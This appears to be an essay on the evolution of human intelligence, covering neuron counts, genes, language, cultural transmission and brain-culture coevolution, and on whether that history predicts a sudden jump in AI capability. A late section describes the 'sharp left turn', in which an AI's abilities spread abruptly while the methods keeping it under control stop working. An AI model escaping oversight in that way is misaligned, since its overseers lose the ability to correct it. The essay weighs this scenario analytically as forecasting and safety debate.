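The giraffe figure comes from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, and the other animal figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers*. The great ape figures are estimates, not direct counts.

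In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so larger brains have fewer neurons per gram. Primate neurons change much less in size, so a primate that doubles its cortex roughly doubles its neurons. A giraffe's cortex, for example, weighs about as much as a gorilla's but has only a fifth of the neurons. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that the human brain fits every scaling rule they have found for primates and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. It has the mass they would expect for that number, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain. They suggest that human ancestors got past an energy limit that still holds back the brains of other apes, and Herculano-Houzel credits cooking, which gets more energy out of food.

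Doubling the cortex may not take much genetic change. Neurons descend from progenitor cells, and early in development each progenitor divides into two more, doubling the pool. One extra round of division could in principle turn a cortex of 8 billion neurons into one of 16 billion. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments with organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One phase of progenitor division lasted 17.5 hours in the human tissue and 12.8 hours in the chimpanzee tissue, which is consistent with small changes in timing having large effects on size.

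Geneticists have found genes that act at this stage and work only in the human lineage. One of them, ARHGAP11B, began as an incomplete copy of another gene after the split from chimpanzees. Marta Florio and colleagues reported in 2015 that when they introduced it into mouse embryos, one type of progenitor multiplied and the normally smooth cortex sometimes folded. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into small monkeys called marmosets, and the fetuses grew a larger cortex with more folds. The team ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the gene to adulthood and found that they had a larger cortex and more flexible memories than ordinary mice. Jan Fischer and colleagues (2022) used organoids to show that adding the gene to chimpanzee tissue increased the number of progenitors, while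 blocking it in human tissue reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level.

The NOTCH2NL genes delay the moment when progenitors stop dividing and become neurons. When Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) deleted them from human organoids, the tissue matured early and stayed smaller. Chimpanzees have related copies, but these don't work.

These experiments show that a single gene can enlarge a cortex, but they don't show how much of humans' lead in intelligence comes from any one gene. Neanderthals also had both kinds of gene, so neither kind can explain a change that happened only in *Homo sapiens*.

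More neurons can explain greater intelligence only if an increase in quantity can produce new kinds of thinking. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that it can. They use "information capacity" to mean the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special skill such as inferring what others think or building sentences, partly because people also outperform other primates on tasks that use none of these skills.

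In one such task, an animal has to learn that the odd one out of three wooden objects hides food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to choose correctly 90% of the time and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials, and six-year-olds took 96. The gap in memory is similar. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in a single five-hour session, while baboons needed three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

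Small differences in working memory can also determine whether an animal can learn a rule at all. To notice that the sequence ABAB repeats a pair, a learner has to hold four items at once. A learner with room for only three gets as far as ABA, which isn't enough to show the repetition. Even without such cut-offs, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with capacity. Read and colleagues estimated that chimpanzees can hold roughly two items in working memory and people roughly seven. Two symbols can form four sequences of two items and 128 sequences of seven, so a capacity three and a half times as large allows 32 times as many patterns.

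A weakness of these comparisons is that culture has already improved the human brains in them. Cantlon and Piantadosi grant that children learn the odd-one-out rule faster partly because people instruct them, and that learning language lets children hold more in memory. Someone who knows the word "hundred", for example, doesn't have to keep ten tens in mind. So some of the extra capacity is a result of human culture and can't also be its original cause.

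Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure, so the number of neurons can't be all that matters. The human brain may also differ in its proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports that the prefrontal area makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the prefrontal area grew about as much as the trend among apes would predict. But they also attribute the human advantage to a denser cortex, which is hard to reconcile with Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human cortex has the volume expected for its number of neurons.

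On this account, new rules came within reach one at a time as capacity rose. The account does not require many of them to have arrived together.

### One new ability

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue for a much sharper step in *Why Only Us* (2016). They reduce the core of human language to one operation, Merge, which joins two units into a set that can itself be used as a unit. Merge turns "saw" and "birds" into {saw, birds}, and then adds "Ana" to make {Ana, {saw, birds}}. The operation can be repeated without limit. Berwick and Chomsky think that a single mutation gave one person this ability, and that the mutation spread because it improved that person's private thinking.

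Berwick and Chomsky's best evidence is how little syntax other apes acquire. Kanzi, a bonobo that grew up with symbols and spoken English, could understand sentences but had trouble with phrases that join two nouns, and his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old's. Berwick and Chomsky also argue that Merge can't have evolved in stages, because a creature either has it or lacks it. And they think language appeared within roughly 100,000 years, too short a time for several mutations to have spread one after another.

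The emphasis on private thought also matters because a mutation that helped only with conversation would have been useless to the first person who had it. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* makes the same case and separates language from communication altogether. On that view, we can learn little about syntax from the history of animal calls.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument from time. They accepted all of Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked how likely one big mutation is compared with several smaller ones. A mutation has to occur and then spread through the population, so they worked out the probability of each.

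Let *s* be the reproductive advantage a mutation gives, so that carriers have twice as many offspring as other people when *s* = 1. In a population of reasonable size, the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone is about 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)), which is 49% for *s* = 1 and 9% for *s* = 0.1. A mutation with a large advantage has a good chance of spreading once it exists, so Berwick and Chomsky are right that one could have spread in time.

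Large helpful mutations rarely arise. In the model, the share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*), so about 5% reach 0.1 but only about one in ten trillion reaches 1. A mutation of the larger size is five times as likely to spread as one of the smaller size, but it is roughly 500 billion times as rare.

De Boer and colleagues then simulated mutations accumulating until their advantages added up to 1. A single mutation practically never reached that total alone, though nearly every run included at least one fairly large mutation, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Under these assumptions, a mutation that spreads has an average advantage of about 0.07, so it takes roughly fifteen to reach the total. They can spread at the same time rather than one after another, which removes the supposed shortage of time.

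The 30 in the formula is based on a small set of virus mutations, and nobody has equivalent data for humans. The virus data gave values between 37 and 53, but de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. If the true value for humans were as low as 7.5, about one helpful mutation in 1,800 would double the number of offspring, which is still rare but no longer absurdly so.

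The model also measures a mutation's advantage by how many more children its carriers have. A mutation might greatly change how someone thinks but add few children at first, so the calculation would not count it as large. De Boer and colleagues have therefore refuted the claim that several mutations could not have spread in time, but they haven't ruled out a single mutation with a large effect on the mind and a modest effect on family size.

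In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx dispute the argument from logic because an operation that is simple to write down may still need many biological changes before a brain can carry it out. Some evidence also suggests that the ability comes in degrees. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe an experiment in which American adults and children, Indigenous Amazonian adults and macaques learned sequences of symbols that they could extend either in simple order or by nesting. All the human groups tended to nest. The macaques did so only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as the macaques. Among the children, those with better working memory were more likely to nest.

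If Berwick and Chomsky are right, intelligence rose in a single step, within one person's lifetime. The evidence for that is weak. But even if the language faculty took fifteen or so mutations to build, it could still have had a very large effect, for instance by making it easier for people to learn from one another.

### Copying well enough

Transmission fidelity, *p*, is the chance that a skill passes correctly from one individual to the next. Suppose each individual who has the skill shows it to one learner. The inventor counts as one link in the chain, the first learner adds *p* links on average, the second adds *p*², and so on. The expected length of the chain is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*).

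| Fidelity | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If learners copy a skill correctly 95% of the time instead of 90%, the errors halve and the chain doubles in length. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% makes the chain five times as long. An observer of one lesson would hardly notice the difference between a 95% learner and a 99% learner, but a skill that lasts for a hundred links gives many more people a chance to improve it before someone gets it wrong.

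The same sum describes a nuclear chain reaction below its critical point. If each neutron leads on average to *k* more, a single neutron starts a chain of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including itself. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.90 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At *k* = 1 the sum has no limit. A chain with one learner per teacher can reach *k* = 1 only if copying is perfect, but most people with a skill can show it to several others. If each person teaches two learners and 45% of them succeed, each person passes the skill to 0.9 others on average, and it dies out. If 55% succeed, the average is 1.1, and the skill can spread until the group runs out of people to teach.

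Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated what happens when skills can also build on each other. Each group began with two of ten basic skills. At every turn, the group invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland ran 5,000 turns for each group and tried many combinations of rates, with losses making up 20% to 70% of turns. They used a higher loss rate to represent lower copying fidelity, since badly copied skills soon vanish.

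In the simulation, small changes in the loss rate determined whether a culture stayed simple or kept growing. The rates of combination and modification mattered less, and the rate of new invention hardly mattered. Of these three creative processes, combination contributed most to progress. When 60% of turns are losses, a group loses skills faster than it creates them. When 40% are losses, it gains about one skill every five turns, or very roughly a thousand over the whole run. The tipping point therefore arises partly because the simulation adds and removes skills at fixed rates, and real groups might not work that way.

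Laboratory experiments give the idea some independent support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews studies in which people made paper aeroplanes, handaxes or baskets and passed their methods along a chain. The products were more likely to improve over the generations when people could use teaching or language. Herrmann and colleagues' finding that toddlers had their largest lead over apes in social learning also fits the idea.

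Another experiment is harder to interpret because two explanations fit its result. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages from others, but only children learned the third. Lewis and Laland stress that the children taught, explained and imitated. Cantlon and Piantadosi stress that the third stage involved more information, and conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity to copy rather than the tendency.

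Culture as a whole doesn't have to have a threshold just because each skill does. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so as copying slowly improves, fishing becomes secure first and house-building much later. The number of secure skills can therefore grow smoothly even if each one becomes secure abruptly.

The same pattern holds for skills with many steps. If a learner copies each step correctly with probability *p*, a skill of *n* steps is copied intact with probability *pⁿ*. For the skill to last ten links on average, *pⁿ* must be at least 0.9. At *p* = 0.90, only skills with a single step last that long. The limit rises to two steps at 0.95, ten at 0.99 and 105 at 0.999. The most complex skill a group can keep grows very quickly as copying errors become rarer, but it never jumps. A sudden change in tools would need a sudden improvement in copying or another process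 that accelerates the change.

Combining existing skills into new ones could be that process. Ten skills can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so a group that keeps twice as many skills has about four times as many ways to make new ones. This would make culture grow faster and faster once skills began to last, although not every pair is worth combining.

Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that exact copying can fail when conditions vary, because the learner's materials and surroundings are never quite the same as the teacher's. They think learners who copy roughly and then adjust by trial and error may pass a skill on more reliably. If so, faithful transmission depends on both how closely learners watch and how well they can work things out for themselves.

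### Brains and culture in a loop

Better copying explains why knowledge might accumulate, but not why brains kept growing for millions of years even though larger brains need more food and make births more dangerous. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brain growth and the accumulation of knowledge drove each other. A bigger brain can store more useful knowledge. A group with more knowledge can feed more people, and a larger group has more knowledge worth learning. Individuals with brains large enough to learn it then have more surviving children, which favors still larger brains.

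They tested this with a simulation of 50 groups of ten individuals over 200,000 generations, which they equate to five or six million years. Individuals could learn alone or from others, and natural selection acted on their brain size and on how they learned. A brain with no knowledge in it carried a 1% risk of death at size 10, 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Useful knowledge reduced the risk, but brain size limited how much an individual could know.

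Most simulated species ended up learning mainly alone, but a few reached cumulative culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues say a species has done so when an individual working alone would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching the group's average knowledge. When every individual began as a social learner, species could reach cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once transmission fidelity passed 0.85. When every individual began by learning alone, which is closer to the likely starting point, fidelity had to be nearly perfect.

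The difference comes from what biologists call a fitness valley, a stage at which a trait that will later be useful is harmful. The first social learners find nothing worth copying in their group, so they do worse than those who work things out for themselves. The species most likely to cross the valley had clever ancestors that had already discovered a good deal alone. They also lived where a little knowledge helped a lot, and their most knowledgeable individuals had only slightly more children than the rest. This could explain why many animals learn from each other but only one lineage built a civilisation.

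Muthukrishna and colleagues compared the species in their simulation with real primates. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Traits | Simulated species that learn mostly from others | Simulated species with some social learning | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry |
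| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

The first two rows fit well, but the last two don't, especially in the middle column, where Muthukrishna and colleagues place chimpanzees and capuchins. They warn that the comparison is imperfect, because the simulation tracks a second round of learning that is more like human adolescence than a young monkey's childhood. They also knew the primate figures in advance, and their model assumes the links from brain size to knowledge and from knowledge to survival. The simulation therefore shows that the loop could work, but it is much weaker evidence that the loop is what happened.

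Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar runaway process in a separate simulation. It was more likely when some learned behaviours helped the learner and others helped the whole group. Rivalry could also produce a loop. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes the older idea that individuals evolved larger brains to outwit one another, which forced their rivals to evolve larger brains in turn. Either loop would make brains grow faster and faster, so the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found in the fossils doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

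A loop of this kind produces very slow growth for a long time, then faster and faster growth until something stops it. Muthukrishna and colleagues think that difficult births eventually limited brain size, but that knowledge kept growing because people specialised, taught more deliberately and spent longer learning. Cultural growth could therefore speed up after brains had stopped growing, as it did when people took up farming.

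Even the bursts and pauses in the archaeological record might have occurred without any change in the brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* simulates populations in which some inventions allow the population to grow, which produces more inventors. Purely by chance, runs with identical settings produced patterns ranging from long plateaus with sudden bursts to steadier growth.

### Combining and separating the explanations

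The explanations based on more neurons, better copying and the loop between brains and culture are compatible. A brain that can hold a longer sequence can also copy one. Better copying builds up more knowledge, which in turn favors larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that genes such as NOTCH2NL helped the lineage enter this loop. Language fits too, since *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists it, along with shared attention and an understanding of other minds, among the things that may have made copying more accurate. In this combined account, brains and copying improved gradually, and knowledge grew rapidly once skills lasted long enough to build on. Only the strict version of Merge doesn't fit, because it holds that Merge appeared all at once and succeeded because of its benefits to private thought.

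Training experiments can show whether apes and monkeys lack an operation or lack capacity. If they lack the operation, they should fail however short the sequence and however long the training. If they lack capacity, they should manage short sequences and fail as the sequences get longer. The macaques that learned nested sequences are evidence for limited capacity. So is the finding, cited by Cantlon and Piantadosi, that adults solving analogies fall back on surface features when they have to remember something else at the same time.

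Genomes offer another test. If Berwick and Chomsky are right that Neanderthals lacked Merge, a single mutation for syntax should appear in every living person and be missing from Neanderthals. De Boer and colleagues report that geneticists have found few changes that all modern humans share and archaic humans lacked, and that none is specifically linked to language. Many genes still have unknown functions, so geneticists may yet find such a link.

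Researchers could separate capacity from copying by giving apes and children of the same age two versions of a task with the same number of steps, one to work out alone and one to learn from a demonstration. If the two groups differed only on the demonstrated version, that would suggest copying explains the difference. Existing results are mixed. Two-year-olds do about as well as apes on physical problems, but children aged three to five learn the odd-one-out rule about eleven times as fast as chimpanzees. The older children already have a good deal of language, so the result for two-year-olds may be closer to the difference that brains alone make.

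The order of events would be the best evidence about the loop between brains and culture. If greater brain capacity was enough, brains should have grown before tools became complex. If copying mattered most, tools could have advanced quickly with little change in the brain, for instance after people began to teach. If brains and culture drove each other, both should have developed together over many thousands of generations. The skulls and tools of the last 700,000 years seem to fit this last pattern best, but their dates are too rough to settle the question.

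## Does the human case predict a jump in AI?

Whatever mixture of neurons, copying and culture set people apart, a modest change to an ape's brain ended in an enormous gain in capability. Some forecasters infer that AI will jump too. Their reasoning has five parts:

1. The human lineage became far more capable within a few million years, after hundreds of millions of years in which animals grew only slightly cleverer.
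2. The brain changed much less than its achievements did.
3. The explanation lies in the nature of intelligence. Somewhere above the level of an ape, small improvements to a mind bring large gains in what it can do.
4. AI has not yet made those gains, and developers will come upon them as suddenly as evolution did.
5. AI will therefore probably jump at some point.

Evidence from skulls, tools and tests on apes gives the first two premises reasonable support, although the leap looks less sudden when examined closely. Most of the dispute is about whether intelligence itself or the way evolution works explains the leap, and whether AI has already made the gains.

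### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about these questions in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.

Yudkowsky imagines two observers discussing the first hominids with language. They have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligent species. One suspects that brains will soon be able to design complex machines within centuries, a task that takes evolution hundreds of thousands of years. The other finds this absurd, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like it. He adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

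The sceptic reasons sensibly but turns out to be wrong because, Yudkowsky argues, nothing in the earlier record indicated what language would do. But he has chosen the one occasion on which the sceptic would have been wrong. An observer who had predicted a takeoff after every earlier improvement in nervous systems would have been wrong each time.

Yudkowsky also suggests a mechanism, which he calls a cascade. Perhaps hominids became better at modelling other minds, which helped them model their own, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, where those who could outwit their rivals had an advantage. Natural selection need not have sped up. It happened upon a series of improvements, each of which made the next more likely. Yudkowsky says he is guessing at the order of events and has a sample of one.

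Hanson measures progress by population and resource use. He counts three great accelerations, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and finds that they changed the growth rate by similar amounts. If better brains mattered far more than other innovations, the first acceleration should have been much larger than the other two. He also lists five events that stand out in the fossil record, from the first cells about 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals about 0.6 billion years ago. He argues that the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable than these, though he grants that the record is poor.

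Yudkowsky doubts that population is the right measure. Farming may have multiplied the number of people by a hundred, but it can't have increased their useful thinking as much. He thinks farming mattered because settled farmers began to trade regularly and record debts, which led to writing, and because their surpluses supported specialists. Hanson is measuring power over the world and Yudkowsky is measuring capability, so Hanson's three accelerations don't rule out a single jump in capability.

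Extrapolating from the earlier accelerations, Hanson expects AI to bring an economy that doubles about once a month, some 300 times faster than today's. That would be a huge change of slope, but it would be spread across the whole economy.

Hanson's other explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that species can't copy each other's genes, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire the better brain that early humans gained. People can copy each other's inventions, so whoever makes one first keeps only a limited lead. Yudkowsky answers that a person could not install an AI's improved software in a human head. Hanson asks why other AIs couldn't use it.

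This part of the debate concerns who would get ahead, but capability could jump whether or not anyone did. If chimpanzees had somehow learned language from our ancestors, both species would still have become much more intelligent, without a gap opening between them.

By the end of the debate, Hanson said he still did not understand what Yudkowsky was inferring from the sizes of chimpanzee and human brains. He accepted that evolution had probably left many improvements to find, but he did not think this showed how easy they would be to find, or how much of a mind's ability comes from its design rather than its accumulated knowledge.

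### The argument from brain growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much extra intelligence each further investment in a mind brings. If returns diminish steeply, each improvement requires far more investment than the last, and progress soon becomes very slow. He argues that hominid brains show no sign of such steeply diminishing returns.

His argument starts with how an animal divides its energy among its brain, its immune system and everything else its body needs. The marginal fitness return on the brain is the number of extra surviving offspring that one more unit of energy used there would bring. If the immune system had a higher return, animals that moved energy to it from the brain would leave more offspring, so selection would favor that shift until the two returns were about equal.

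The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking would bring few additional offspring, or if extra neurons would add little extra thinking, selection should favour the smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Similarly, a household that already has enough light spends less on electricity when it buys more efficient bulbs, but a household with too little light may buy so many lamps that its bill rises. Economists call this increase in use the Jevons paradox.

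Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure, or about three times by the volumes given earlier. He concludes that the marginal return on a larger brain rose as the brain's design improved.

He admits that this shows the direction of the effect but hardly anything about its size. It does rule out some extreme views, such as the view that every equal gain in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last. If that were true, people would have needed brains perhaps a hundred times as large as those of *Australopithecus*.

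Brains might also have grown for other reasons. If cooking made energy easier to obtain, as Herculano-Houzel thinks, our ancestors could have supported larger brains without any better design. If accumulated knowledge made larger brains worth having, as Muthukrishna and colleagues argue, some of the benefit came from culture. Fitness is also different from intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person of his time, had only one child. He also allows that if people chose the wittiest available partners, a tiny mental advantage could have brought disproportionately many offspring.

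His second line of evidence is timing. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become much harder to find, the later stage should have taken much longer than the earlier one.

Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably increased as competition among hominids came to depend more on brains. A critic could say that this increase hid steeply diminishing returns, but he argues that it couldn't have. A mutation with a fitness advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of size *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations. If the advantage shrinks to 0.3%, the mutation takes 8,750 generations and is about a tenth as likely to spread at all. If each improvement had brought a much smaller benefit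 than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

He adds that diminishing returns should let rivals catch up. Among the millions of poisonous species, none has pulled far enough ahead to dominate the rest, but humans have done so in intelligence.

Even if all of this is right, it shows that returns to evolution's efforts did not collapse between apes and humans, which is not enough to show a jump. Yudkowsky himself describes the relationship between selection and intelligence as a straight line, or somewhat better than one. On a straight line, steady effort brings steady progress. To get a jump, he needs either a threshold or effort that grows with the AI's intelligence because the AI is improving itself, and evolution gives no example of a mind that redesigned its own brain.

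Yudkowsky also has to show that the evidence from evolution applies to engineering. He argues that people can plan, imagine a whole design and correct it before they build anything, so what was easy for evolution shouldn't be hard for them. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but engineers make them easily. He would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because the two species share nearly all their brain structures and evolution took much less time to get from the first to the second than to reach the first.

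He allows one exception, if developers match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like its mind, as they matched people at chess with programs that could do nothing else. The short distance between *Homo erectus* and modern humans would then be little guide to how far AI still had to go.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano made the best-known objection in 2018, in the post that also proposed the four-year doubling test. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Selection favours traits that help individuals have offspring now, so it can't favour a skill for its benefits to distant descendants. An individual who passes on knowledge may also gain little from doing so, even if the group gains a lot.

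On this account, traits that evolution selects for improve gradually, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Apes could go for millions of years with hardly any culture because selection favored other traits. Once selection began to favor culture, or abilities that led to it, progress was quick.

Unlike evolution, AI developers select for usefulness throughout. If a simple change makes a system better at building on earlier knowledge, they have a reason to find it while systems are still weak, even though its benefit is small then. Progress would then come through many modest gains rather than the single large one that evolution produced. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly even if human intelligence did not.

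He adds that this possible explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. For example, a forecaster might start with a 20% chance that intelligence is jumpy by nature. She might also think that, if it is smooth by nature, evolution's changing priorities still had a 20% chance of producing a leap like the human one. Even if a jumpy nature made the leap certain, the leap would be only five times as likely as it would be if intelligence were smooth. Her odds would rise from 1:4 to 5:4, and her probability from 20% to 56%, which is a large change but far from proof. The change would be smaller if she gave evolution's changing priorities a higher chance of producing the leap.

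In a written response from his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky starts from the fact that human brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, yet could later build a nuclear power station. Evolution added rather few genes between chimpanzees and people, so he concludes that a small change to something like a chimpanzee must be able to open up a great many fields at once. He takes this as a fact about which minds are possible, which holds whatever evolution was selecting for.

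He also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance. In his view, Christiano points out that conditions were different for evolution and then falls back on assuming that progress is smooth, instead of working out what the human record implies about the curve and adjusting it for AI.

Yudkowsky grants that AI may follow a somewhat different path. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the numbers in a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. It can absorb shallow patterns from far more data than any animal encounters. He describes GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, as broader than an animal at a comparable stage but less deep. He still thinks researchers may come across the deeper kind of generality before the shallow kind has transformed the economy.

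His response works well against the claim that the human case is irrelevant. It doesn't show that developers would get the whole gain at once, because we don't know how well the intermediate species could have learned engineering. *Homo erectus* might have been able to learn a tenth of what people can. If so, someone breeding hominids to run power stations would have seen partial success long before full success, which is roughly what Christiano predicts for AI.

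### Could developers make the same mistake?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reduced the disagreement to two questions. Could simple changes have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs?

Christiano's argument depends on two claims: that evolution passed over simple changes that were available, and that AI developers will not do the same for long periods. Ngo counts a change as simple if moderately strong selection for culture could produce it in perhaps 100,000 years, far less than the time since humans and chimpanzees split. If no simple change was available, the abruptness comes from minds themselves. If developers also pass over simple changes for long periods, AI can jump for the same reason apes did.

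Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, though he found both hard to define. One reader multiplied the two, got 15%, and asked why Ngo wasn't 85% sure that Christiano was wrong. Multiplying assumes the answers are independent, but Ngo thinks the questions are closely connected. Without that assumption, the chance of a yes to both could be anywhere from zero to 30%, so Christiano's argument has at least a 70% chance of failing. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because after so many layers of argument and reply he was no longer confident that these were the right questions.

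For the first question, he weighed three explanations of why other animals have so little culture.

| Explanation | Ngo's confidence that it matters most | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until a species has other skills | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Culture would be useful, but selection on individuals seldom favours it | 45% | Developers could avoid the jump |
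| Cultural skills are complex and depend on other mental skills | 15% | A jump is more likely |

The first explanation fits Lewis and Laland's finding that small gains in copying accuracy can decide whether culture builds up. The second is Christiano's. Language is useless to a lone speaker, listeners may be deceived, and those who receive good advice may never return the favour. Ngo pointed out that altruism faces similar obstacles but has still evolved in many species, often starting among relatives. He nevertheless gave the second explanation the most weight, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. If the third is right, a new ability can come quickly once its foundations are in place, even for developers who have wanted it all along.

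On the second question, Ngo doubts that researchers are so much better than evolution at noticing what matters. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

The longer such an oversight lasts, the more performance could jump when researchers correct it, depending on how ideas combine with computing power. Suppose performance is the two multiplied together, and a neglected idea would double it. The idea adds 10 points if researchers find it when computing power is 10, but 1,000 points if they find it when computing power is 1,000. If performance is instead the sum of the two, the idea adds the same amount whenever they find it, and that amount becomes less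 noticeable as computing power grows. Ngo thinks AI may have moved from something like the sum to something like the product, as researchers came to rely less on hand-built knowledge and more on general methods that exploit large computers.

Developers leave the details of a neural network to the training process. They may select for tasks that are easy to score and hope that wider ability follows, as it did when GPT-3 was trained to predict text. Evolution produced human intelligence in much the same way, by selecting for survival and reproduction.

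A commenter objected that Ngo had misunderstood Christiano's argument, which was that evolution "wasn't trying" to produce culture, not that it was bad at doing so. The commenter compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, to understand relativity, and learns it quickly because he already knows other mathematics. His ability in algebra would seem to jump while his ability in physics rose steadily, but the jump would reflect what he had chosen to study rather than anything peculiar about algebra.

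Ngo replied that culture does eventually help a species survive and multiply, so it is just as fair to describe evolution as optimizing poorly for fitness. But the commenter's version is more useful to forecasters because it implies that even clumsy developers will see smooth progress in whatever they select for. Its weakness is that developers may be able to select only for the parts of general usefulness that they know how to score.

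### A sharp left turn

In 2022, Soares named another version of the argument the "sharp left turn". In it, an AI's abilities spread abruptly across many fields, as human abilities did, while the methods that kept it under control stop working.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes the comparison that often underlies the fear of a jump in AI. Evolution slowly built brains that learn within a lifetime, and those brains then gained abilities faster than evolution could provide them. People who draw the parallel expect gradient descent to build something inside a network that learns much faster than gradient descent can teach it.

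Pope accepts that humans took such a turn but attributes it to a peculiarity of evolution. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and only its genes are passed on. A brain that makes two small updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. If culture saves one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as genes can improve. On this account, the turn came when people could pass on what they learned, even if individual brains kept improving smoothly.

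Pope argues that AI developers never had that bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short-lived learners that are then deleted. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering everything they had learned would not add much.

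He finds no sign of a billionfold imbalance in experiments that nest one learning process inside another. In a well-known system of this kind, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the jump in humans, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

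Pope's estimate treats every update as equally valuable, which nobody can check. The figure of 100,000 could be off by a large factor in either direction without weakening the argument, since even a ratio of a thousand would look like a leap in the fossil record. It is harder to explain why the channel opened in humans, since chimpanzees also watch one another but don't build up knowledge in this way. If a little extra memory or slightly more accurate copying made the difference, then a small improvement in individual ability did have an outsized effect, as Yudkowsky says. Pope would reply that AI is already past that point, because it learns from the writings of humans, who began accumulating knowledge long ago.

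### A leap that can happen only once?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that people differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, and that gaining each was a change from nothing to something. A species can go from no physics to physics only once, though it can then make its theories more accurate.

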